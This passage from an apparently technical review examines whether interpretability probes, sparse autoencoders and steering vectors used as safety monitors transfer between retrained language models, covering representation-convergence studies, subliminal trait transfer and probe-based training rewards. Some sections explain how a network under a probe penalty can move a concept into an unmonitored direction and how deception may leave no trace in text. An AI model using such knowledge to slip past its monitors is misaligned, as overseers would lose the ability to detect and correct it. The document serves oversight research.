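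The rotation restored the activity of individual features much less well than it restored the reconstruction. McCann correlated each feature's activity in the two networks on the same text. Depending on the layer, the rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, and 15–51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. A monitor built on a single dictionary feature could therefore fail even after a rotation that restores nearly all of the explained variance.

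A high reconstruction score after rotation may mainly show that the rotation aligned the two networks' covariances. In a much smaller network that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, the SAE scored between 0.94 and 0.98 even on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

### Dictionaries that matched too well

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each network and compared the decoder vectors without rotating them. About 98% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and in the middle layers of Pythia the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. Such close matches are hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the networks. If each SAE had learned its own network's directions, a feature's best match among 4,096 unrelated vectors in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.18.

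McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But rotating the network changes both the direction an SAE should detect and the direction it should write, so it ought to affect both the encoders and the decoders.

A shared SAE seed would explain the match more simply. If two decoder vectors each kept a cosine of 0.96 with the same initial vector, they would still have a cosine of about 0.92 with each other. They may well have stayed that close to their initial values, because McCann's Pythia data contained only 65,536 tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Decoders that barely changed could still give good reconstructions, because 4,096 random vectors can be combined in many ways to rebuild a 512-dimensional activation, and the encoder can learn which ones to use.

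McCann does not say whether the SAEs shared a seed, so the match between them could come from shared starting values rather than real features. Training the second SAE from a different seed would settle this. Rotating one dictionary into the other's coordinates would probably settle it too, because the rotation should improve the match if the features are real and destroy it if the match comes from the starting values. McCann's rotation result doesn't depend on the answer, because the rotations were fitted to activations, not dictionaries.

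### Steering in the wrong coordinates

A *steering vector* is a vector added to a network's activations to push its behaviour towards a concept. A common choice is the *mean difference*, the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. In one Pythia network, McCann computed mean differences for positive sentiment, large numbers and a choice between names, then added them unchanged to the other copies.

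The steering vectors changed the other networks' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original network's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a change and not its direction. The vectors clearly disrupted the other networks, but it is unknown whether they pushed sentiment the wrong way, or any particular way. McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another network, but did not test rotated vectors.

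The results are more encouraging for the bracket network, which outputs how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the sequence is still valid. One set of five copies shared the same frozen input and output weights. A vector for nesting depth worked about equally well in every copy, because the shared output weights fix the direction that represents depth. A vector for suppressing the "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength in the other copies. At low strength, a third vector, for closing brackets, had no effect on the original network but lowered accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

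Freezing the output weights could therefore fix a direction before training begins, for use in a reward function. But this works only for quantities that the network is trained to output, much as the labels fixed the position of the cat map in Mehrer and colleagues' classifier. A developer who could label deceptive intent throughout training would have less need for a readout of it.

### Two rules for moving a vector

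If the map between two networks is a rotation, probes and steering vectors move in the same way. For other linear maps they don't. Suppose that, on the same text, the activations of networks A and B satisfy

**h**_B ≈ *M***h**_A + **b**.

Adding a steering vector **δ** to **h**_A changes the right-hand side from *M***h**_A + **b** to *M***h**_A + *M***δ** + **b**. The offset **b** is the same in both, so the steering vector for B is *M***δ**.

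A probe has to give B's activations the score it would have given A's. This requires the reverse map, **h**_A ≈ *N***h**_B + **c**. Substituting it into the probe's score gives

**w** · **h**_A ≈ **w** · (*N***h**_B + **c**) = (*N*ᵀ**w**) · **h**_B + **w** · **c**.

The probe for B is therefore *N*ᵀ**w**. The constant **w** · **c** doesn't affect how the probe ranks inputs, but it matters for a monitor with a fixed threshold. For a rotation, *N* = *M*ᵀ, so *N*ᵀ = *M* and the two rules are the same.

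Suppose networks A and B each have two neurons and are identical except that the second neuron's values are ten times as large in B. A steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 10) in B, because the second neuron must change ten times as much to have the same effect. A probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), because a smaller weight offsets the second neuron's larger values. Moving the probe by the steering rule would instead give (1, 10), and its output would depend almost entirely on the second neuron.

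Moving an SAE requires the probe rule for its encoder vectors and the steering rule for its decoder vectors. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved SAEs this way between models of different sizes from the same family. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty that made each approximately undo the other. The moved SAEs were clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because they could use only as many dimensions as the smaller model had. But starting training from a moved SAE cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance on Pythia-160M by 30% to 50%, even counting the computation used to fit the maps.

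### Reading transfers better than writing

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested both rules on three models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. These models differ in much more than their seeds, so they are a harder case than a network retrained with a different seed.

Even within one model, the best probe and the best steering vector were different directions. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

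**w**_λ ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ **Δ**,

where **Δ** is the mean difference and Σ describes how much activations vary among examples with the same label. When λ is very large, this is just the mean difference. When λ is smaller, it gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. That helps a probe, which has to ignore irrelevant variation, but a steering vector only has to push in a direction that changes the behaviour. For truthfulness, the best probes had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect when both disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

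Sadeghi and Becker measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. The table shows the results for truthfulness. The probe columns show the moved probe's AUROC margin above 0.5 as a share of the margin for the receiving model's own probe. The steering columns show the moved vector's effect as a share of the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference.

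| From → to | Probe, probe rule | Probe, steering rule | Probe, rotation | Steering, steering rule | Steering, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
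| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

Using the wrong rule hurts results most when Gemma is one of the networks. This is probably the same problem as in the two-neuron example, on a larger scale, because Gemma's activations vary enormously in some directions that have little to do with the concept. A fitted rotation moved probes about as well as the probe rule in these six cases, but it did worse when moving sentiment probes into Gemma.

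For truthfulness and sentiment, probes moved to another network kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and moved steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65% to 79% and kept a larger share than steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases. The cases reuse the same three models, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests.

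Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which gives probes an advantage. *N*ᵀ**w** is exactly the readout one would get by training a linear model on B's activations to predict the old probe's scores on the same neutral texts, so only one number per text has to be predictable. A steering vector needs *M* to be accurate for everything in B that the vector affects. The maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on texts about the concepts, which seems to have hurt steering more than probing.

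*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found a similar gap with a nonlinear map and whole activations. In three pairs of models, the map took one model's activation for a question and picked out the other model's activation for the same question from 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time. But when the mapped activation replaced the receiving model's own, it steered the output towards the right question in only one pair, in 23% of trials. The paper is a single-author preprint with 30 trials per pair, so it is weak support by itself.

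One of the concepts Sadeghi and Becker tested concerns the model's own state, which makes it closer to what a safety monitor needs to detect. They trained probes to predict which factual questions a model would not answer correctly in any of six attempts. These sets of questions overlapped only moderately between models (Cohen's κ between 0.56 and 0.65), yet probes moved to another model kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC. In most of these failures, the model said it didn't know, so the probes mainly detect that a model is about to decline to answer. A model's activations could be quite different when it conceals an answer it knows.

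### Moving a set of monitors

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason to expect linear maps between networks. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by a matrix Λ to get a score for every token. If two networks always give the same scores, then Λ_B**h**_B = Λ_A**h**_A. As long as no direction in B's final layer is invisible to Λ_B, one can solve for B's activation:

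**h**_B = (Λ_BᵀΛ_B)⁻¹ Λ_BᵀΛ_A **h**_A.

The two final layers are therefore related by a linear map, which need not be a rotation. The argument applies only to the final layer, and it requires the two networks to give identical scores. Retrained networks don't, but Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for networks that nearly agree.

Lee and Kondor then point out that moving probes between networks doesn't require the whole activation to correspond. If *k* probes form the rows of a matrix *W*, any change **z** with *W***z** = 0 leaves every probe's score the same, so a map can ignore it. They call what remains the *probe-visible quotient*, which has at most *k* dimensions. They prove that if linear probes can compute the same set of scores from two networks, the visible parts of those networks correspond exactly, however different the rest may be.

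In their main experiment, Lee and Kondor moved 11 probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without using any labels from Mistral. The moved probes scored an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment, 0.93 for toxicity, 0.82 for content that breaks moderation rules and 0.77 for harmful content, all within 0.07 of their scores on Qwen. The score for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, fell from 0.97 to 0.67. In a network with random weights, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of the success depended on what Mistral had learned. They also used the moved probes to choose the best of eight answers from Mistral, which reduced the share of harmful requests that Mistral complied with from 74% to 58%.

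The drop for jailbreaking shows that a map's average performance can hide poor results on particular tasks. Chen and colleagues also found uneven results. Averaged over eight tasks, probes moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. But steering vectors that make a model answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and badly for others when moved between two sizes of Gemma 2. In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning, which cover most of the concepts a monitor looks for, tended to transfer either well or badly.

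Lee and Kondor argue that restricting the map to the visible part helps with this, because it shows when a new concept lies outside the set of probes. They left privacy violations out of the set and then tried to move a probe for them. The moved probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on Mistral with a map between whole activations and 0.68 with the restricted map. They count the first result as a hidden risk, since without labels nobody would know that the probe was reliable. But it was reliable, so the experiment shows the drawback of restricting the map more clearly than the benefit. Someone moving a known probe can add it to the set.

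The right layer may also differ between networks. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,000 conversations to learn which layers correspond and how to map between them, for 42 ordered pairs of models. Each layer of one model corresponded to a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and matching each layer to only one other made the maps less accurate. Steering vectors and probes for false statements also transferred better with the learned correspondence than with a fixed pairing of layers. Learning the correspondence should help with retrained networks too, since Rivière and Trott found what seemed to be the same attention head in layer 3 of some seeds and layer 4 of others.

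### What a move costs

A rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 free parameters, and determining them takes 511 paired activations. Each pair supplies 512 numbers, but because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, the first pair fixes only 511 parameters, the second 510, and so on down to one. 511 tokens is about a page of text, though noisy data would call for many more.

| What the developer fits | Free weights in 512 dimensions | What it needs |
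|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted linear map | 262,144 | The same text in both networks |
| Rotation | 130,816 | The same text in both networks |
| A readout that predicts the old probe's scores | 512 | The same text in both networks |
| A new probe | 512 | Labelled examples in the new network |

If the labelled examples for the original probe still exist, fitting a new probe is usually easiest, because it doesn't require the old network and avoids errors from mapping between networks. Moving a probe makes more sense when the labels were expensive, or when they described the old network's own behaviour and would be wrong for the new one. Lee and Kondor's moved probes for toxicity and sentiment did at least as well as new probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the receiving model, so moving a probe can save a few hundred labels. One still needs some labels to check the result, as the jailbreaking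 probe shows.

### Copies that keep their coordinates

A fine-tuned copy starts with its parent's coordinates, so an old probe may work on it without a map. How long this lasts depends on how much the activations move as training continues. McCann compared two checkpoints from one Pythia-70M run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The fitted rotation between them was 16.81 from the identity, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.72 by the formula above, compared with 0.0006 for two different seeds. Much of the final layout was therefore already present after 2% of training.

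The monitor in the earlier example was right 93% of the time on its own network. A cosine of 0.72 would reduce its accuracy to about 86% with the threshold reset. The SAE trained on the early checkpoint did far worse when applied unchanged to the final one, with an explained variance of −0.86, which a rotation raised to 0.73. A moderate change of direction can leave a single readout fairly accurate but ruin a reconstruction that uses thousands of directions. This comparison covers one layer of one run, and the average cosine may not apply to the direction a particular probe uses.

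The coordinates seem to move less later in training. In the bracket network, an SAE from step 30,000 still explained 90% to 95% of the variance at step 58,000 without any rotation. Kissane and colleagues (2024, cited in McCann) reported that SAEs trained on a base language model usually transfer to its chat version with little extra training. These results suggest that a probe should often still work after ordinary fine-tuning, but none of them comes from testing a probe before and after. Fine-tuning on data unlike the original could also move the coordinates more than continued training on the same data does.

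Shared starting weights also let one network pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on those numbers, and it acquired the same preference. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. In a smaller experiment, a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits, but only if both networks had started from the same initial weights.

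A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change **Δθ**. On any set of inputs, its outputs differ from the student's by about *J***Δθ**, where *J* contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J***Δθ**. The dot product of this step with **Δθ** is a positive multiple of ‖*J***Δθ**‖², so it is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the two networks start from different weights, **Δθ** is no longer the difference between their weights, and the argument fails.

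Old probes may keep working for longer if a developer builds each new model by fine-tuning the last one. But training one of these models on text written by another could pass on unwanted traits, even after the developer has removed every visible sign of them from the text.

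## Does greater scale make a fixed readout possible?

Moving a probe to a new network requires activations from that network, so the developer has to wait until the network has learned the concept. A fixed readout would avoid the wait if every training run represented the concept in the same direction. The retrained networks in the experiments so far were small, and larger networks trained on more data might vary less in how they represent the world.

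### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are approaching one shared representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and sentences are both partial records of the same events, and a network that learns enough from either will recover how the events are related.

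Their measure is nearest-neighbour overlap, here the average share of an input's ten closest neighbours that two networks have in common.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs. Models that solved more of 19 benchmark tasks shared more neighbours with one another. However, 60 of the 78 were ResNets trained on a wide range of image collections, some synthetic, so the weaker models may have differed mainly because they learned from different pictures.

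The second comparison gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, even though most of the models had trained on only one kind of data. The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement. More detailed captions raised the scores, so the scores probably fall short of 1 partly because short captions leave out information.

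"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Every extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that must do many things. The second is capacity. If one representation is best, two large networks are more likely to be able to express it than two small ones, which may settle on different approximations. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple fits, and there are fewer of those.

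### Correcting the scores for size

Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and Gröger and colleagues showed that both properties can raise a similarity score even when the representations have not become more alike. Width matters because the CKA between unrelated layers grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, which was as high as eight in the comparison of pictures and captions. Depth matters because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. With more layers, there are more pairs that could score high by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

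Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with the shuffling method from the section on similarity indices. For each shuffle, they pair the pictures with the wrong captions, using the same pairing for every layer, and repeat the search for the best pair of layers. With 200 shuffles, they sort the 200 scores and the real score *s* from lowest to highest and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold τ, which unrelated representations exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

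If the real score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.60, or 0.17. A perfect match still scores 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seem to place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

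### Neighbours, trees and distances

Even neighbourhood agreement depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the set of pictures and captions from 1,024 to a million. With *k* still at ten, the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models became much weaker.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected to the word "local". Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure of who is near whom with global measures of distance, so the measures differed in two ways at once. The paper added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connected all the inputs using the set of links with the smallest total length, called a *minimum spanning tree*, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap rose with capability much as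 neighbour overlap did.

They then gave each shared link less credit if its length differed between the models, using the weight

exp(−|log *d*_A − log *d*_B| / τ),

where *d*_A and *d*_B are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length cuts the credit to 39%. Stricter settings necessarily lower the scores, but they also flattened the trend with capability, for neighbours and trees alike. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

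*From Plato to Aristotle* replies to all three papers. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links the trees shared were of this kind, so tree overlap mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than chance but showed no clear trend with size, so the trees are weak evidence for global convergence.

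Overlap falls on larger sets partly because ten neighbours are a smaller share of the inputs, which makes the comparison much finer. They are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million. When *k* grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable in most of the paper's tests. The finer comparison doesn't by itself explain why the trend with capability weakens.

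The reply to Gröger and colleagues concerns the search for the best layers. The chance level of CKA for a pair of layers is √(*D*_A*D*_B)/(*n* − 1), where *D* is the participation ratio from the section on similarity indices and *n* is the number of inputs. Layers whose activity spreads over many directions therefore get higher CKA scores by chance. When the maximum over all layers is calibrated, the pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the highest real score. The table gives an invented example.

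| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest real score | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Threshold for that pair of layers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Highest threshold for any pair | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Score calibrated with that pair's threshold | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Score calibrated with the highest threshold | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The larger model has the better match, but a different layer with a high chance level reverses the order. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend in CKA with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. Gröger and colleagues were right that a search needs correcting, but their result shows only that this evidence is inconclusive about global convergence.

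The trend may also depend on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it persists for newer language models when the captions are clean and informative. Agreement between vision and language models was far below agreement between models of the same kind, so comparing vision models with language models probably understates how similar retrained networks are.

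### From different models to different seeds

All of these studies compare models that differ in architecture, data or training objective, whereas a fixed readout has to work when the seed changes. Sharing an objective should help. *From Plato to Aristotle* analyses an idealised form of *contrastive* training, in which a network learns to distinguish inputs that occur together from inputs that don't. With enough data, learners trained on two different contrastive objectives rank all distances in the same order, but one compresses the long distances. Learners with the same objective also converge on the same distances.

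Fehlauer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on scale and seeds, although they measured predictions, not internal features. They compared five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The reconvergence late in training, described in the first section, was faster in larger models and hardly happened in the smallest. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions.

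The reconvergence began at about the time the models became better at using earlier text, an improvement that the paper links to induction heads. Induction heads may help stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two changes coincided. The broad pattern also appeared when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words, showed the same late divergence and reconvergence, though its public checkpoints start too late to show the earlier stages.

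By the end of training, agreement between seeds was strong on tokens that were almost certain from the context and weaker on less predictable ones. Among the less predictable tokens, agreement varied little with how unpredictable the token was. The largest of these models is also tiny by current standards, so extrapolating from it to a model a thousand times larger would be risky.

In the experiments in earlier sections, greater scale made internal features more similar across seeds by some measures but not others. Wider networks were easier to merge and stitch, and they had a higher CKA between seeds, though some of that rise may be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe. But their individual neurons matched hardly any better, the larger GPT-2 had a smaller share of universal neurons, and larger dictionaries often shared a smaller fraction of their features. Size helped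 most clearly on measures that ignore the layout or allow researchers to fit a map first.

### The same distances in different directions

Suppose one network represents each of four pictures with two numbers, and a second network uses the same representation rotated by 90 degrees.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | (3, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Pine | (3, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Dog | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
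| Cat | (1, 3) | (3, −1) |

In both networks, the distance from the oak to the pine is 1 and the distance from the oak to the dog is 4.24. Every other distance matches too, so the networks have identical neighbours, identical trees built from those distances, and a CKA of 1. A monitor for pictures of trees, set using network A, flags any picture whose first number is above 2. It flags the oak and the pine in network A, but the dog and the cat in network B.

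No amount of convergence in these scores can rule this out, because all of them depend only on distances or similarities between inputs, which a rotation preserves. The same is true of the endpoint that Huh and colleagues derive for an idealised contrastive learner *f*. Its representation satisfies

*f*(*x*_a) · *f*(*x*_b) = log [*P*(*x*_a | *x*_b) / *P*(*x*_a)] + *c*,

where the probabilities describe how often two observations occur close together, and *c* is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on the world. But if *f* satisfies the equation, so does *Qf* for any rotation *Q*, because (*Qf*(*x*_a)) · (*Qf*(*x*_b)) = *f*(*x*_a) · *f*(*x*_b). Two networks could both reach the Platonic representation exactly and still place the concept of a tree in unrelated directions.

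More data doesn't remove this freedom. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves a version of this for a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input **x** to *E***x** and rebuilds it as *WE***x**. Replacing *E* with *VE* and *W* with *WV*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *V*, gives the same output for every input, so adding inputs can't distinguish the two versions. Distances between the compressed inputs depend on *V*ᵀ*V*, which describes how far *V* stretches the space. In an idealised form of gradient descent, the starting weights determine this stretching, so the distances differ between seeds however much data there is.

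With weight decay, *V*ᵀ*V* is the same in every run that reaches the lowest loss, so the distances agree. But rotating the compressed space doesn't change the total size of the weights, so weight decay doesn't determine the rotation. The theorem covers only this simple model, and several of the paper's predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions. Those predictions were about how closely distances agree, and the space can be rotated whether or not they hold.

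If the rotation is random, greater width makes a fixed readout slightly worse, because the typical cosine between a direction and its rotated version falls from 0.044 in 512 dimensions to 0.011 in 8,192.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related problem from the philosophy of mind. They argue that showing that two systems organise their inputs alike doesn't establish what any particular internal state represents. A developer would have to establish that separately before relying on a monitor.

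### Cheaper translation

Convergence in geometry is still useful if the translation can be fitted after the new network exists. If the distances between representations are the same in two networks, a rotation can translate between them, and it has about half as many free parameters as an unrestricted linear map. Huh and colleagues suggest that a shared geometry might even allow translation without matched inputs.

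Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested how far a rotation goes. For each word *t*, they found the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. They computed it as

**v**_t = *J*ᵀ**u**_t,

where **u**_t holds the output weights for the word and *J* describes how small changes in the layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. They compared these directions in 23 language models from five families, with up to 32 billion weights. In late layers, the average CKA between models from different families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. They used the debiased version of CKA, so width should not have inflated it.

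They then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to move the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. Adding a moved direction to the receiving model changed the probabilities of other words in much the same pattern as adding that model's own direction. In late layers, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map, so the rotation achieved 92% of the linear map's correlation.

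Normalization may be part of the reason. Murphy and Brostow show that a layer that first divides the residual stream by its size can compensate for a rotation or an overall change of scale, but not for an uneven stretch. A network's function therefore determines the angles between its directions but not their overall rotation. This applies to one network at a time, and they acknowledge that it can't explain why two separately trained networks should have similar angles.

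The similarity between model families rose with model size up to about a billion weights and then levelled off. These models came from different developers, and nobody has yet run the same test on many seeds of one large model, where the agreement could be higher. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that even larger models will have much more similar geometries, and the rotation would remain even if they did.

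### What would fix the coordinates

Developers could make concepts appear in predictable directions by giving successive networks something in common besides their data. Each way of doing this is a design choice, not a result of greater scale.

One option is to freeze the output weights and reuse them in every run. Lee and Kondor showed that a linear map relates the final layers of two networks whose scores match for every token. If the networks also share their output weights, and every direction in the final activations affects the scores, then their final activations must be the same. If their scores are only similar, their final activations should still be similar in the directions that strongly affect the scores. Greater scale could help because larger models seem to agree more closely in their predictions.

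The guarantee covers only the final layer. An earlier layer might write a concept into the residual stream for a later layer to use and then erase. Different seeds could use different directions for this without changing the output. In the bracket networks with frozen output weights, the direction for nesting depth worked in every copy, but other directions did not transfer as well. Deceptive intent seems more like the concepts that can stay internal, since a network can deceive without expressing that intent in its output.

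Sharing only the list of tokens is a weaker measure, because each run then learns its own output weights. A developer could still decide before training to monitor the direction **v**_t for a chosen word, such as "lie", and compute it in each new network without labelled examples. The method would be fixed in advance, but the readout's weights would differ between runs. At the first training step, the direction would be meaningless because the network's weights are random. Even later, a direction that makes the model more likely to write "lie" might not be active when the model is lying.

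Another option is to start every run from the same weights, but this isn't enough by itself. In the earlier merging experiments, image classifiers with identical starting weights stayed connected only if they had also shared the first part of training. A larger successor also has more weights, so the developer would need a rule for filling in the extra ones. If its layers are wider, a readout built for the old network has too few weights to fit it.

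The last option is to build an asymmetry into the architecture, such as the large fixed offsets that gave neurons stable identities in small image classifiers. Greater scale can also make this less effective, because the more neurons a layer has, the harder it is for the offsets to keep them all distinct.

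## Training a network on its own internal features

A fixed readout usually fails after retraining, but a developer can wait until a network has learned a concept before basing rewards on it. The developer trains the network as usual, fits a probe for the concept, and then continues training with the probe's score in the reward or the loss. This method suits language models because developers already train them in stages. A model first learns to predict text, and by the time later training adjusts its behaviour, it has learned many concepts that a probe could find.

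### Penalties and rewards

Suppose a probe gives a score *p*(**h**) between 0 and 1 for an unwanted concept, and let **h**_θ(*x*) be the activation that a network with weights θ produces for text *x*. The most direct method adds the score to the loss:

*L*(θ) = *L*_task(θ) + λ × average of *p*(**h**_θ(*x*)).

The probe's weights stay frozen, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent computes how each of the network's weights affects *p* through the activations, so it pushes the activations directly against the probe's direction **w**.

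The network can lower this penalty by no longer representing the concept, or by moving the concept to a direction the probe doesn't measure. The second change may not raise the task loss at all, because a transformer with a rotated residual stream can give exactly the same outputs. If the rotation makes the concept's direction perpendicular to **w**, the concept no longer affects the probe's score.

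In reinforcement learning, the score acts less directly. The network writes a response *y* and receives a reward *R*(*y*), which can include a probe's score. A standard *policy gradient* method then changes the weights in the direction

average of *R*(*y*) ∇ log π_θ(*y*),

where π_θ(*y*) is the probability that the network writes *y*, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The reward is only a number that multiplies the gradient. Nothing in the formula differentiates the probe's score, so the weights get no direct push towards activations that would score better. Training can only make some responses more likely than others, although the activations may shift as a side effect.

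With either method, the developer must refit the probe for each retrained network. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a toy model in which three attention heads can each contribute to three features. When training starts from small enough random weights, nearly all of each feature ends up in a single head, which is equally likely to be any of the three. Two runs therefore put a given feature in the same head only a third of the time. Later training can also move a feature within one network. Probes may often still work after ordinary fine-tuning, but training on a probe's score adds another reason the feature might move.

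### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to reduce a language model's hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Checking every claim in such answers normally takes a stronger model with web search. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample, then trained four probes to predict its judgements from Gemma's activations.

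The first probe finds stretches of text that make a factual claim, and the second estimates the probability that the claim is false. When that probability is high, Gemma writes a response in a separate context that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is the probe's score on the response multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so gibberish earns little reward even if a probe scores it highly.

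During training, the model writes a retraction or correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text, and the two reward probes score the frozen copy's activations. Because the probes aren't applied to the trained model's own activations, the model can't raise its reward by changing how it represents concepts internally, only by changing what it writes.

The reward is also limited because the frozen copy's activations show how the original model represents a text, not what the trained model computed while writing it. This works for factual errors, since the text contains the claim. Rewarding honest intentions this way would be harder, because a carefully written deception may leave no detectable sign in the text.

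The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own and 13 from repairing false claims. The other 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer before the model continued, which seems to make it more careful in the rest of the answer. Much of the reduction doesn't depend on training with probe rewards, since the original Gemma, with the same monitoring probes and inserted repairs, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

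The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. The model then corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. The probes' main advantage was their low cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

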